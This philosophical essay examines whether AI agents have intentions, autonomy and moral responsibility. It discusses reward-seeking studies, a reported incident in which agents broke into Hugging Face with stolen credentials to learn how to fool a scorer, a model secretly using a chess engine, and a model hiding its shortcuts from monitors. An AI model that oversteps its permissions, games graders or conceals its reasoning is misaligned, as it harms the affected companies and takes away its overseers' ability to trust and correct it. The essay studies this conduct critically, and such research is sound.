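In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe connected intention with the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a person's reasons. Asked why he is pouring petrol, the man answers that he wants to burn down the garage, and asked why he wants that, he answers that he wants the insurance money. The answers form a chain from the means to the end. Destroying the car is not a step in this chain, and asked why he burned down the barn, he can only answer that he didn't know he was doing it.

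The philosopher Michael Bratman later emphasised the role of intentions in planning. Someone who intends a means has to work out how to achieve it, avoids other plans that conflict with it, and tries again after a failure. The man lights another match if the first goes out, but he doesn't push the car into the fire if the wind changes and the flames miss it. This difference is useful for studying models because an observer can look for it without knowing what a system feels or understands.

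### A test with numbers

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this distinction into a calculation. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had the act made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues refined the idea. Let *a* be the act, *a*′ something else the agent could have done, and *O* the outcome. In the simplest case, the agent intends *O* if

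*EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*a*′, with *O* fixed at the value that *a* would give it)

*EU* stands for expected utility, or how good the agent expects the results to be, with each result weighted by its probability. The formula tests whether the agent would still have a reason to prefer the act if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

Suppose the payout is worth 100 to the man. Against that, he counts 40 for losing the garage, 10 for the petrol and the risk of arrest, and 5 for his guilt about the car. Lighting the fire is then worth 100 − 40 − 10 − 5 = 45 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. Now suppose, for each outcome in turn, that it will happen whatever he does. For the garage, lightning is about to strike it, which would bring the payout and destroy the car just as his own fire would.

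| Certain to happen anyway | Value of doing nothing | Value of lighting the fire | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payout | 100 | 45 | Yes |
| The garage burns down | 100 − 40 − 5 = 55 | 45 | Yes |
| The car burns | −5 | 45 | No |

The test counts both the end and the means as intended, but not the car. The barn doesn't enter the calculation, which uses the man's own utilities and probabilities, because he didn't consider it. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, agents can intend only outcomes that they believe their acts can affect. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Although Louis wanted his uncle dead, he did not kill him intentionally.

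Mixed motives require a more complicated test. Suppose the man hates his neighbour, and destroying the car is also worth 100 to him. Lighting the fire is now worth 100 + 100 − 40 − 10 = 150. If the payout were certain anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 100, so he would still light the fire for revenge. If the loss of the car were certain, he would still light it for the money. The simple test therefore implies that he intended neither, which is absurd. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by testing sets of outcomes. If both outcomes were certain, doing nothing would be worth 200 and he would stay at home, so he intended both. They use the smallest set that has this effect, so that side effects don't count as intended.

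What someone is judged to have intended can also depend on which alternatives are considered. In another of their examples, a person can save Tom and Jim by ruining a pair of new shoes, save only George and keep the shoes, or do nothing. The person values each life saved at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1 for the trouble. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so the person saves George. Compared with doing nothing, this looks like an attempt to save a life. But if the shoes were safe in any case, saving Tom and Jim would be worth 19. Once that option is included, the person also intended to avoid ruining the shoes. Similarly, anyone judging an AI agent that broke a rule has to decide whether to compare its action only with doing nothing, or also with reporting that it could not finish the task.

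### Trying the test on models

Nobody can read a model's utilities off its weights, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version of the test. The observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system then acts differently.

They apply it to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put a coin in front of it, it still ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin was therefore not enough of a reason for what it did, and it seems to have learned to reach the end of the level. A second program had trained with coins in many places, and it stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it. By this test, only the second program intended to get the coin, although both collected it on ordinary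 levels.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. In another trial, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys first and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", so getting the user to say "monkey" was an intended means to "banana".

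A third trial shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since it refused once the user already knew how. It more likely refused because the added sentence named the explosive and so made it clear what the text was about. Ward and colleagues also suggest that the sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the researchers changed more than the one outcome they meant to. This is hard to avoid with a language model, because the only way to tell it that something is certain is usually to add text to the prompt, and that text can have other effects.

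The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if the room is going to be warm anyway, so by this standard it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may cover any system that adapts to changes, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Passing the test therefore shows that a system's behaviour depends on an outcome, but not whether the system understands the outcome or whether the outcome matters to it.

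Failing the test does not excuse anyone either. The man with the garage did not intend to destroy the car, but he did so knowingly, and his neighbour has good reason to blame him. Some legal definitions of intent include side effects that are almost certain.

### What training teaches a model to aim at

In reinforcement learning, an automated program called the grader often produces the scores used to train a model. A model that scores well might be trying to do what its developers want, or it might be trying to get a high score from the grader. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, and introduces an experiment to measure this.

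Models that are told in a prompt that the grader and the users disagree sometimes recognise the prompt as a test. One model sided with the users because, it reasoned, graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. They trained two copies of each model. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

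In earlier trials, a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style of code might have concluded that users liked it too, and adopted it to please them. When the documents describe the grader and the users as having opposed preferences, a move towards the grader's preference can't be explained this way. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, the users or the leadership). On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for each model.

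The team then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had explicitly promised its supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. With about 300 attempts for each figure, it broke the promise this often:

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
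|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages close to 0 or 100 have little room to change, so the researchers compared log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), for their coding tests. On that scale, the difference in this test grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The coding tests, which used harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks, showed the same trend on average. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, changed comparatively little over the run.

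The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had learned from any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word in nine cases out of ten. This version therefore seems to break its promise as a means of winning the grader's approval, and to stop when it no longer expects that approval. But approval might itself be a means, rather than the last link in Anscombe's chain. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance to prevent developers from modifying it.

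These were unfinished versions of o3, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. But a second experiment supports their interpretation. They compared gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, with a version that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

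Reinforcement learning could encourage reward-seeking because guessing what the grader will reward helps with nearly every task, whereas a trick that suits one task doesn't help with the others. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect models to rely more on such guesses as developers scale up this kind of training. More varied training may not remove the trait, because a reward-seeking model that guesses correctly still gets full marks.

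### What moved the agents at Hugging Face

In the 2026 break-in, an OpenAI model entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest outside account of what motivated the attackers is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written.

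OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Most were separate runs of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Each agent's task was to break into a piece of test software through one particular weakness and retrieve some data as proof. Under its instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. The instructions therefore ruled out what the agents did, so they did more than take an instruction to score well too literally.

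The test's creators say that about 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and soon worked out what data they had to submit, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

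As METR understands it, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had. The attack made sense only given their false belief, much as if the man had burned down his garage without knowing that the insurer's cheque was already in the post. Someone who looked only at the facts would find no purpose for the break-in, which is why tests of intention use the agent's own beliefs.

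The first reports gave a simpler motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and counted every motive that each one expressed:

- 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the test.
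- 66 had a broader interest in obtaining passwords or computers that the agents could share.
- 44 were exploring to see what they could find.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30. These counts are rough because an AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the classifying and METR had no time to check its work in detail. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

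None of the listed motives was to damage Hugging Face, so harming the company does not seem to have been any agent's end. Entering its systems and reading its private data were means. The agents behaved as Bratman would expect of someone who intends a means, since they divided up the work, asked each other for help and looked for another way in when one failed. The formal test is whether they would have attacked if they had already known how the scorer worked, and most of them probably would not have. Activity fell when the attack turned up nothing useful about the scorer, but many of the runs also ended abruptly at that time, so the fall is weak evidence. METR could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

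When an agent has no permission to read data, reading it and defeating the company's control over it are the same event, so the security violation is not a side effect. A defender of the agents might reply that they intended only to read the data. Some had asked for access to private datasets, a few had received it, and the others would presumably have been just as happy with permission. But a burglar who would gladly have accepted the jewels as a gift still intends to take them. If describing an act more narrowly could turn a means into a side effect, a man who burns his property for the insurance could say that he intended only to produce ashes that an insurer would pay for.

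Other harms do look like side effects. For example, Hugging Face had to shut the agents out of its systems, which helped none of the agents. At least some of the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part at all. A third kept using the company's stolen credentials but held back from restarting or deleting its machines because of the ethical risk, so it seems to have treated further damage as something to avoid.

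On 4 July, before the attack, agents used one of OpenAI's internal systems so heavily that it broke down. This was probably an accident, and it worked against the agents, because OpenAI investigated the failure and replaced the system, which erased the messages they had left there. METR did not study what those agents had expected.

The agents' goals are less clear than their methods. Several agents put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others, which they would not have done if each had cared only about its own score. One agent noted in its reasoning that the task did not tell them to help each other. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases, so this willingness to help may come from training, as reward-seeking does.

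OpenAI's explanation puts more weight on persistence. Reece (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks as they used more reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers want. Persistence alone doesn't demonstrate a purpose, since the first CoinRun program also kept running to the right whatever happened to the coin. But the agents at Hugging Face repeatedly changed their methods and dropped projects that led nowhere, which is much better evidence of a purpose than repeating the same movement.

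### Written reasons and actual causes

Much of the evidence about motives at Hugging Face comes from text that the agents generated before they acted. That text may be misleading, just as people sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. In dedicated tests of two o3 versions, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30% to 32% of the records but actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the grader.

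The experiment with the two copies avoids this problem because the researchers changed what the model believed and observed what it did. It is better evidence of a cause than anything METR could obtain from its records. But it concerns one simple choice between two parties, while the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing long plans in circumstances nobody had designed. Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that models can aim at a grader's approval, and the written reasoning suggests that many of the agents were doing so.

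### The intentional stance

So far, phrases like "the agents wanted" have been a convenient way to explain what happened. Machine learning researchers often write, more carefully, that a system acts "as if" it had a goal, though Ward and colleagues complain that it is not clear what this means. Daniel Dennett, whose test for agency List uses, thought that in many cases there is no deeper fact about whether such a system really has the goal.

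Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people predict from its materials and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume it will do what its designer built it to do, as when they rely on an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can expect it to protect its queen. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour people can reliably and extensively predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

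Critics object that successful prediction is evidence only about behaviour. Two systems could behave identically but work differently inside, and perhaps only one of them would have a purpose. Reward-seeking is a real example. Throughout training, an observer could accurately predict what a reward-seeking model does by assuming that it wants to do what its developers intend, but be wrong about its aim.

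Dennett has a good answer to this example. A careful user of the intentional stance must also predict what a system would do in other circumstances, and the two kinds of model behave differently when the grader and the developers want different things. Observing a wider range of behaviour therefore corrects the mistake.

The objection is harder to answer if the two systems would behave alike in all circumstances, as a person and a huge table of stored responses might. For actual models, researchers can respond by examining internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic in which researchers altered Claude Fable 5's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader. The model then behaved differently and earned lower scores in training. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of awareness of the grader in around 5% of sampled training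 episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

These findings suggest that some models contain a state that represents what the grader rewards and helps steer their behaviour. A functionalist could reasonably call that state an aim, and a table of stored responses has no such state. So in these cases, saying that a model seeks approval describes part of what causes its behaviour, as well as predicting it. METR's report on the agents at Hugging Face contains no evidence of this kind, so the case that those agents had purposes rests on their behaviour and what they wrote.

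A critic can still reply that a state may steer behaviour without the result meaning anything to the system, and that a real purpose requires intrinsic intentionality. These experiments can't settle that disagreement, but it makes little difference to a regulator trying to prevent harm, who can predict an agent's behaviour either way. If an agent breaks into a company as a means to an end, blocking one route will probably lead it to look for another. It might help more to remove the reason for the attack, for instance by letting agents report that a task is impossible without losing marks. If the harm is only a side effect, the agent may choose a harmless route when one is just as easy.

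Dennett did not think that acting on purposes was enough to make a system blameworthy. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, explains that he considered being an intentional system necessary but not sufficient for being a moral agent. She suggests that artificial agents might have a status similar to that of infants and complex animals, which act on purposes although nobody regards them as moral agents.

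## Whether a system that follows learned patterns can act autonomously

Autonomy, in one sense, means governing oneself by reasons and values of one's own. Infants and dogs act on purposes, but unlike adults, they can't ask whether a purpose is worth having. An adult who craves a cigarette may also want to be free of the craving, and may live by that wish for years. An AI agent that runs for days without supervision is autonomous in an engineer's sense, but it might still lack this capacity to govern itself.

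A common reason for thinking that a language model cannot act autonomously is that it only follows patterns it has learned from data. Keshet builds this into an argument about responsibility.

### From commitment to responsibility

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality (states that mean something to the agent itself) and the capacity to take one's acts as one's own.
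3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take their acts as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants knows what they have taken on, can tell later whether they did it, and can admit it if they didn't. Keshet thinks nothing like this happens in a model, because the computation behind each output involves no endorsement and no reference to itself.

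The opening premise may seem too strict, since people also blame each other for oversights. A man who forgets to collect a friend from hospital can be blamed even though he never decided to leave her there. Keshet can reply that he is still the sort of agent who makes commitments, unlike a person during a seizure.

The claim that commitment requires inner meaning is easier to question. A company that signs a lease is committed to paying the rent, even though it has no mind of its own to which the lease could mean anything. Fenoglio describes a view, associated with the philosopher Robert Brandom, that a commitment is a social standing. People keep track of what each of them has undertaken and hold each other to it. This view doesn't automatically imply that models can have commitments. The company, unlike a model, has staff who understand the lease, and Fenoglio doubts that a model takes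 part in the mutual assessment that commitments depend on. But if the view is right, Keshet needs a further argument to show that a system without inner meaning can't have commitments.

Keshet counts a person as free if they weigh competing reasons and do what seems best, even if the past and the laws of nature had already settled the outcome. This is compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism. A model therefore can't fail Keshet's test merely because it is a mechanism. If it fails, it must be because its states mean nothing to it (the issue behind symbol grounding), because it doesn't respond to reasons, or because it doesn't own what it does.

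Keshet responds to Dennett's intentional stance by arguing that even if attributing beliefs to a system yields useful predictions, this doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the system. He also considers the objection that models generate sophisticated moral arguments. He replies that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A barrister might also argue both sides on successive days, but her friends can see whether she keeps the promises she makes outside court. A better test of a model is therefore whether it keeps a promise when it could gain by breaking it.

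### Chance, probabilities and reasons

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. When a person rolls dice to pick a restaurant, the choice they make is to use the dice. Courtenage (2023) uses a similar example in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* to argue that randomness can't make a machine free, because the designers, not the machine, chose to include it.

Randomness doesn't rule out choice either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Kane's view that people shape their characters when they are torn between two options and nothing determines which they take. For example, a nurse might have reasons both to stay with a frightened patient and to go home to her sick child. Kane thinks that whichever she does, she does for her own reasons. If a model had reasons for each of two plans, a random draw between them wouldn't take those reasons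 away, but the model would need to have reasons in the first place.

Keshet writes that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs "fully" characterise how a model works. Even if they do, that doesn't rule out also describing the model as acting for reasons. A neuroscientist could in principle describe a woman's walk to the pharmacy entirely in terms of cells and electrical signals, without mentioning that her son has a fever. It would still be true that she went because he has a fever, since the signals are how that reason led her to go. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he can't object in principle to combining a physical description with one that gives reasons.

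Describing the mechanism behind a behaviour sometimes discredits an explanation in terms of reasons. Suppose a parrot seems to announce the rain, but its owner discovers that it squawks at the rustle of raincoats, whether or not it is raining. With a model, then, it matters what the probabilities depend on. Suppose an agent clearing disk space gives a probability of 0.95 to deleting a folder of duplicates, but only 0.02 when the folder holds a hospital's only copies of its patient records. These probabilities vary with a reason for keeping the folder. So calling a model's behaviour probabilistic doesn't tell us whether it responds to reasons.

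The comparison with neurons removes an objection to the claim that models can act autonomously, but it isn't evidence that they can. People also know from their own experience what it is like to act for a reason, and they have no such knowledge of a model.

Keshet's account of training leaves out reinforcement learning. He writes that a model's objective captures "statistical regularities in language use", but once scores have changed the weights, the model's probabilities no longer just estimate how people would continue a text. In a simple case, a model can do a task by a shortcut, with probability *p*, or by honest work. If the shortcut scores *r*₁ and honest work scores *r*₂, training pushes the log-odds of the shortcut up, on average, in proportion to

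*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Suppose the shortcut scores 1 and honest work scores 0.6. If the model tries the shortcut with probability *p* = 0.1, the push toward the shortcut is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036, and at *p* = 0.5 it is 0.1. At *p* = 0 there is no push, however high the shortcut's score, because the model never tries it. Random sampling therefore affects which habits a model acquires. In real training many pressures operate at once, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which of them make a trait more common.

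Keshet describes the competence of a model trained in this way as pattern recognition, which omits that the model learned partly from the results of what it did. Learning from results doesn't show that the model chooses, however. A pigeon also learns which button to peck by trying the buttons, and the experimenter decides which one releases the grain.

### Testing a model for reasons-responsiveness

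Keshet argues that models fail even the compatibilist's test, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern their behaviour. The best-known version of that test comes from Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first published in 1998. They hold that people are responsible for an act when the mechanism that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation.

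Some philosophers focus on the process that leads to an act because of an example by Harry Frankfurt. Jones is considering whether to do something, and Black, who wants him to do it, is ready to interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones goes ahead without wavering, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because his own deliberation led to the act and would have responded to good reasons against it. A safety filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers is in Black's position. If the model declines a request by itself, the filter plays no part in the refusal, even though it would have blocked a dangerous answer.

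The process's responses to reasons must form an understandable pattern, though it need not respond to every good reason. A commuter who would stay at home for ten centimetres of snow but set out in a metre of it doesn't grasp how reasons fit together. Fischer and Ravizza also require some receptivity to moral reasons. They distinguish receptivity, which is recognising a reason, from reactivity, which is acting on it, and their critics have examined this distinction. Someone who knows they should leave a party but stays is receptive but not reactive on that occasion.

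Researchers could test whether a model responds to reasons by varying the reasons in a task and keeping everything else the same. If an agent keeps a stranger's holiday photos when it clears a disk, it should also keep a hospital's records, since the reason for keeping them is stronger. Its decision shouldn't change if only the folder's name changes. The instructions shouldn't tell the agent which considerations count, or the test may measure only obedience.

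In an early test, Porter (2024, *Moral Agency in Silico*) gave language models moral dilemmas and then added new facts, such as a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter set the temperature to zero to remove randomness. The models adjusted their decisions, and Porter concluded that they have a functional form of free will. But adjusting is not enough, and a good test also has to check that a model ignores irrelevant facts. A judge who shortens a sentence because the defendant is her cousin, or lengthens it because a crowd is shouting outside, is responding to facts that should not affect her decision.

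*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told that the test would measure its ability to play chess. In all 20 runs it secretly used a chess engine, winning 19 games and drawing one. Hoang suspected that "your ability" could fairly include the tools at hand, and changed only that consideration by adding a file that defined the phrase as what one can work out by one's own thinking. In each of the next five runs, the model read the file, did not use the engine, and lost. Five runs is a small sample, but if the file had made no difference, the chance that the only five games without the engine would be the five with the file is 1 in 53,130.

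The model therefore responded to what the test was meant to measure, even when that meant losing. Its reason for doing so is less clear. It may have respected the purpose of the test, treated the file as one more instruction, or guessed that a grader would now penalise using the engine. The last possibility is serious because, in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, whether o3 kept a promise came to depend heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. o3 was very responsive to reasons, but apparently much more to the grader's preferences than to having promised.

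Models may also recognise a moral consideration without acting on it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models about patients whose drinking, smoking, drug use or bad diet had contributed to their illness. The models assigned responsibility for the behaviour much as people do, but that judgment did not affect their healthcare decisions. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this might be receptivity without reactivity. But the models may have been responding to a different reason, the principle that a patient's faults should not affect their care, which many doctors also hold. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would also have to vary that reason, for instance by asking about a decision that does not involve medical need.

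Keshet's claim that reasons don't govern a model's behaviour is therefore too strong if it is about how models act. Current models adapt to a wide range of considerations, often in sensible patterns. The evidence that they adapt to moral considerations is much weaker when nobody rewards them for doing so. Keshet would add that a model doesn't recognise reasons *as* reasons, but this seems to repeat his point about meaning, which tests of this kind can't settle.

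### Whether a model takes its acts as its own

Keshet also claims that a model has no point of view from which it could endorse or disown its outputs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tested something close to this. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply himself with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

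Lindsey repeated the trials after inserting the internal pattern for "bread" into the model's processing of the sentence, before the reply. The model then accepted the word as its own more often and made up an explanation for it. The pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, and inserting the "bread" pattern after the reply did not make the model accept the word more often. So the model judges whether it meant to say "bread" partly from its earlier internal states, much as a person might remember having been about to say something, and not only from how likely the word is as an answer in the conversation.

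This is a simple form of telling one's own acts from other people's, and Keshet's argument rules it out. The trick also shows how easily an experimenter can mislead the model, although people make similar mistakes. In a Swedish experiment from 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. Most of them didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing it.

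Other results show that the ability is limited. When Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether it detected one, the model detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best settings. It almost never reported one when he had inserted nothing. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the inserted concept. Lindsey stresses that the mechanism may be shallow and that the results don't show human-like self-awareness.

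A model's denials are not reliable either. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally denied that anyone had inserted a concept, even though its internal activity clearly showed the insertion. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had used, improving from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information, where perfect identification would be about 3.2 bits.

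Recognising a word as one's own falls far short of owning an act as a commitment. An agent that owns its acts should also be able to give its real reasons, and models often don't. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised this problem for the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A training accident at Google then led to evidence that training can make the problem worse.

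*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

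Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and did not mention 11 of them. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and did not mention 46. Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less often.

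An employee whose manager scolds him whenever he admits to taking a shortcut may also stop admitting it, but he still knows what he did and could tell a friend. Google's figures don't show whether the model kept a comparable record of its shortcuts and left it out of the text, or whether training weakened the record too. Either way, people can't treat a model's written reasons as a confession, because those reasons depend partly on what training penalised.

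### Designers, manipulators and parents

A model that responded to reasons and owned its acts might still lack autonomy because of where its values came from. Courtenage imagines a schemer who secretly controls a colleague in order to hurt a rival. If the schemer blocks every harmless option, the colleague may still be responsible for hurting the rival, because the colleague may have wanted to do so. But if the schemer changes the colleague's beliefs and desires so that hurting the rival is the only option that comes to mind, the colleague is not responsible, despite feeling free.

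Courtenage argues that every machine is bound by its design. Its designers give it a goal and a way of choosing, and they would have no use for a machine that could depart from either. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not free it, because it would evaluate each change by standards that came from the original design. A company also has a design, but its members have wills of their own that its founders did not create, and they can change its aims.

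One reply is that people's values also come from outside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele in which Ann acquired her values in the normal way, while neuroscientists secretly gave Beth the same ones. Mele thinks only Ann governs herself. Other philosophers answer that nobody has ultimate control over their values, so Beth may be as responsible as Ann. Derk Pereboom compares four murderers. Scientists directly control the first and programmed the second, his culture shaped the third, and the fourth is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any of these cases and the next, so he concludes that none of the four is responsible. Anyone who wants to excuse the model but not the ordinary adult has to find a relevant difference between them.

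In *Probing Networked Agency*, Balogh (2019) proposes that the difference is intent. She argues that a guide dog can share in responsibility and a robot cannot, because the dog had a nature before anyone trained it. Evolution shaped that nature without intent, as far as anyone can show, whereas engineers design a robot for a purpose. Intent does not explain why Beth lacks self-government. We can blame the neuroscientists because they acted intentionally, but if a lightning strike had rearranged her brain in the same way, she would have had no more control over her new values.

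A better explanation is that the neuroscientists overwrote values Beth already had and gave her no chance to judge the new ones. An untrained network has no values to overwrite, so in this respect early training is more like childhood than brainwashing. Retraining a model to reverse tendencies it already has is closer to what happened to Beth, if those tendencies count as values.

Courtenage also overestimates how well designers control the result. A successful manipulator gets the behaviour they wanted, whereas OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. But unwanted behaviour doesn't prove autonomy. If the neuroscientists had accidentally given Beth a passion for arson, it would be no more her own than a passion they had meant to give her.

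The comparison with upbringing fails mainly because parents' control over a child's values fades. Parents shape those values before the child can object, but the child also hears from friends, teachers and books that the parents didn't choose, and can eventually use one influence to criticise another. Fischer and Ravizza think that people come to own the way they make decisions by taking responsibility for it, which roughly means seeing that their choices have effects and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them. Parents lose most of their power over a child during this process. Evolution never had that kind of power, since it gives individuals general drives such as hunger and can't later correct their opinions.

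A developer's power over a model doesn't fade in this way. The developer can compare several versions and keep the most convenient one, or retrain a released model if its opinions cause problems. If parents could rerun their daughter's adolescence until she turned out as they liked, she would be much more like Beth than Ann.

Courtenage accepts that a machine with a sufficiently general design might have enough freedom to be responsible, and imagines a robot that has to learn for itself how to make people happy. He admits he can't say how general the design must be. Today's general-purpose models are loosely designed in some respects, since the same model can plan a wedding or look for a bug in a program. Developers control the models' conduct much more tightly, by deciding what they should refuse and how they should treat people. Developers could loosen that control and let a model revise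 its own values, but doing so now would be a serious risk to other people's safety, given how readily some models have learned to please a grader.

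## Whether a model can be morally responsible for harm

Someone else's control excuses people from blame only if it removes a capacity that blame requires. Hospitals closely control how nurses work, but we still blame a nurse who knowingly gives a patient the wrong drug. A developer's tight control over a model therefore doesn't by itself settle who is to blame for what the model does. We also need to know which capacities blame requires and whether a model has them.

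### Three conditions for holding an agent responsible

List and Philip Pettit proposed a test in *Group Agency* (2011), a book about whether companies and other organised groups can be agents. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies it to AI. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets these conditions:

- It faces a choice that matters morally, in which it could do something right or wrong.
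- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge its options.
- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

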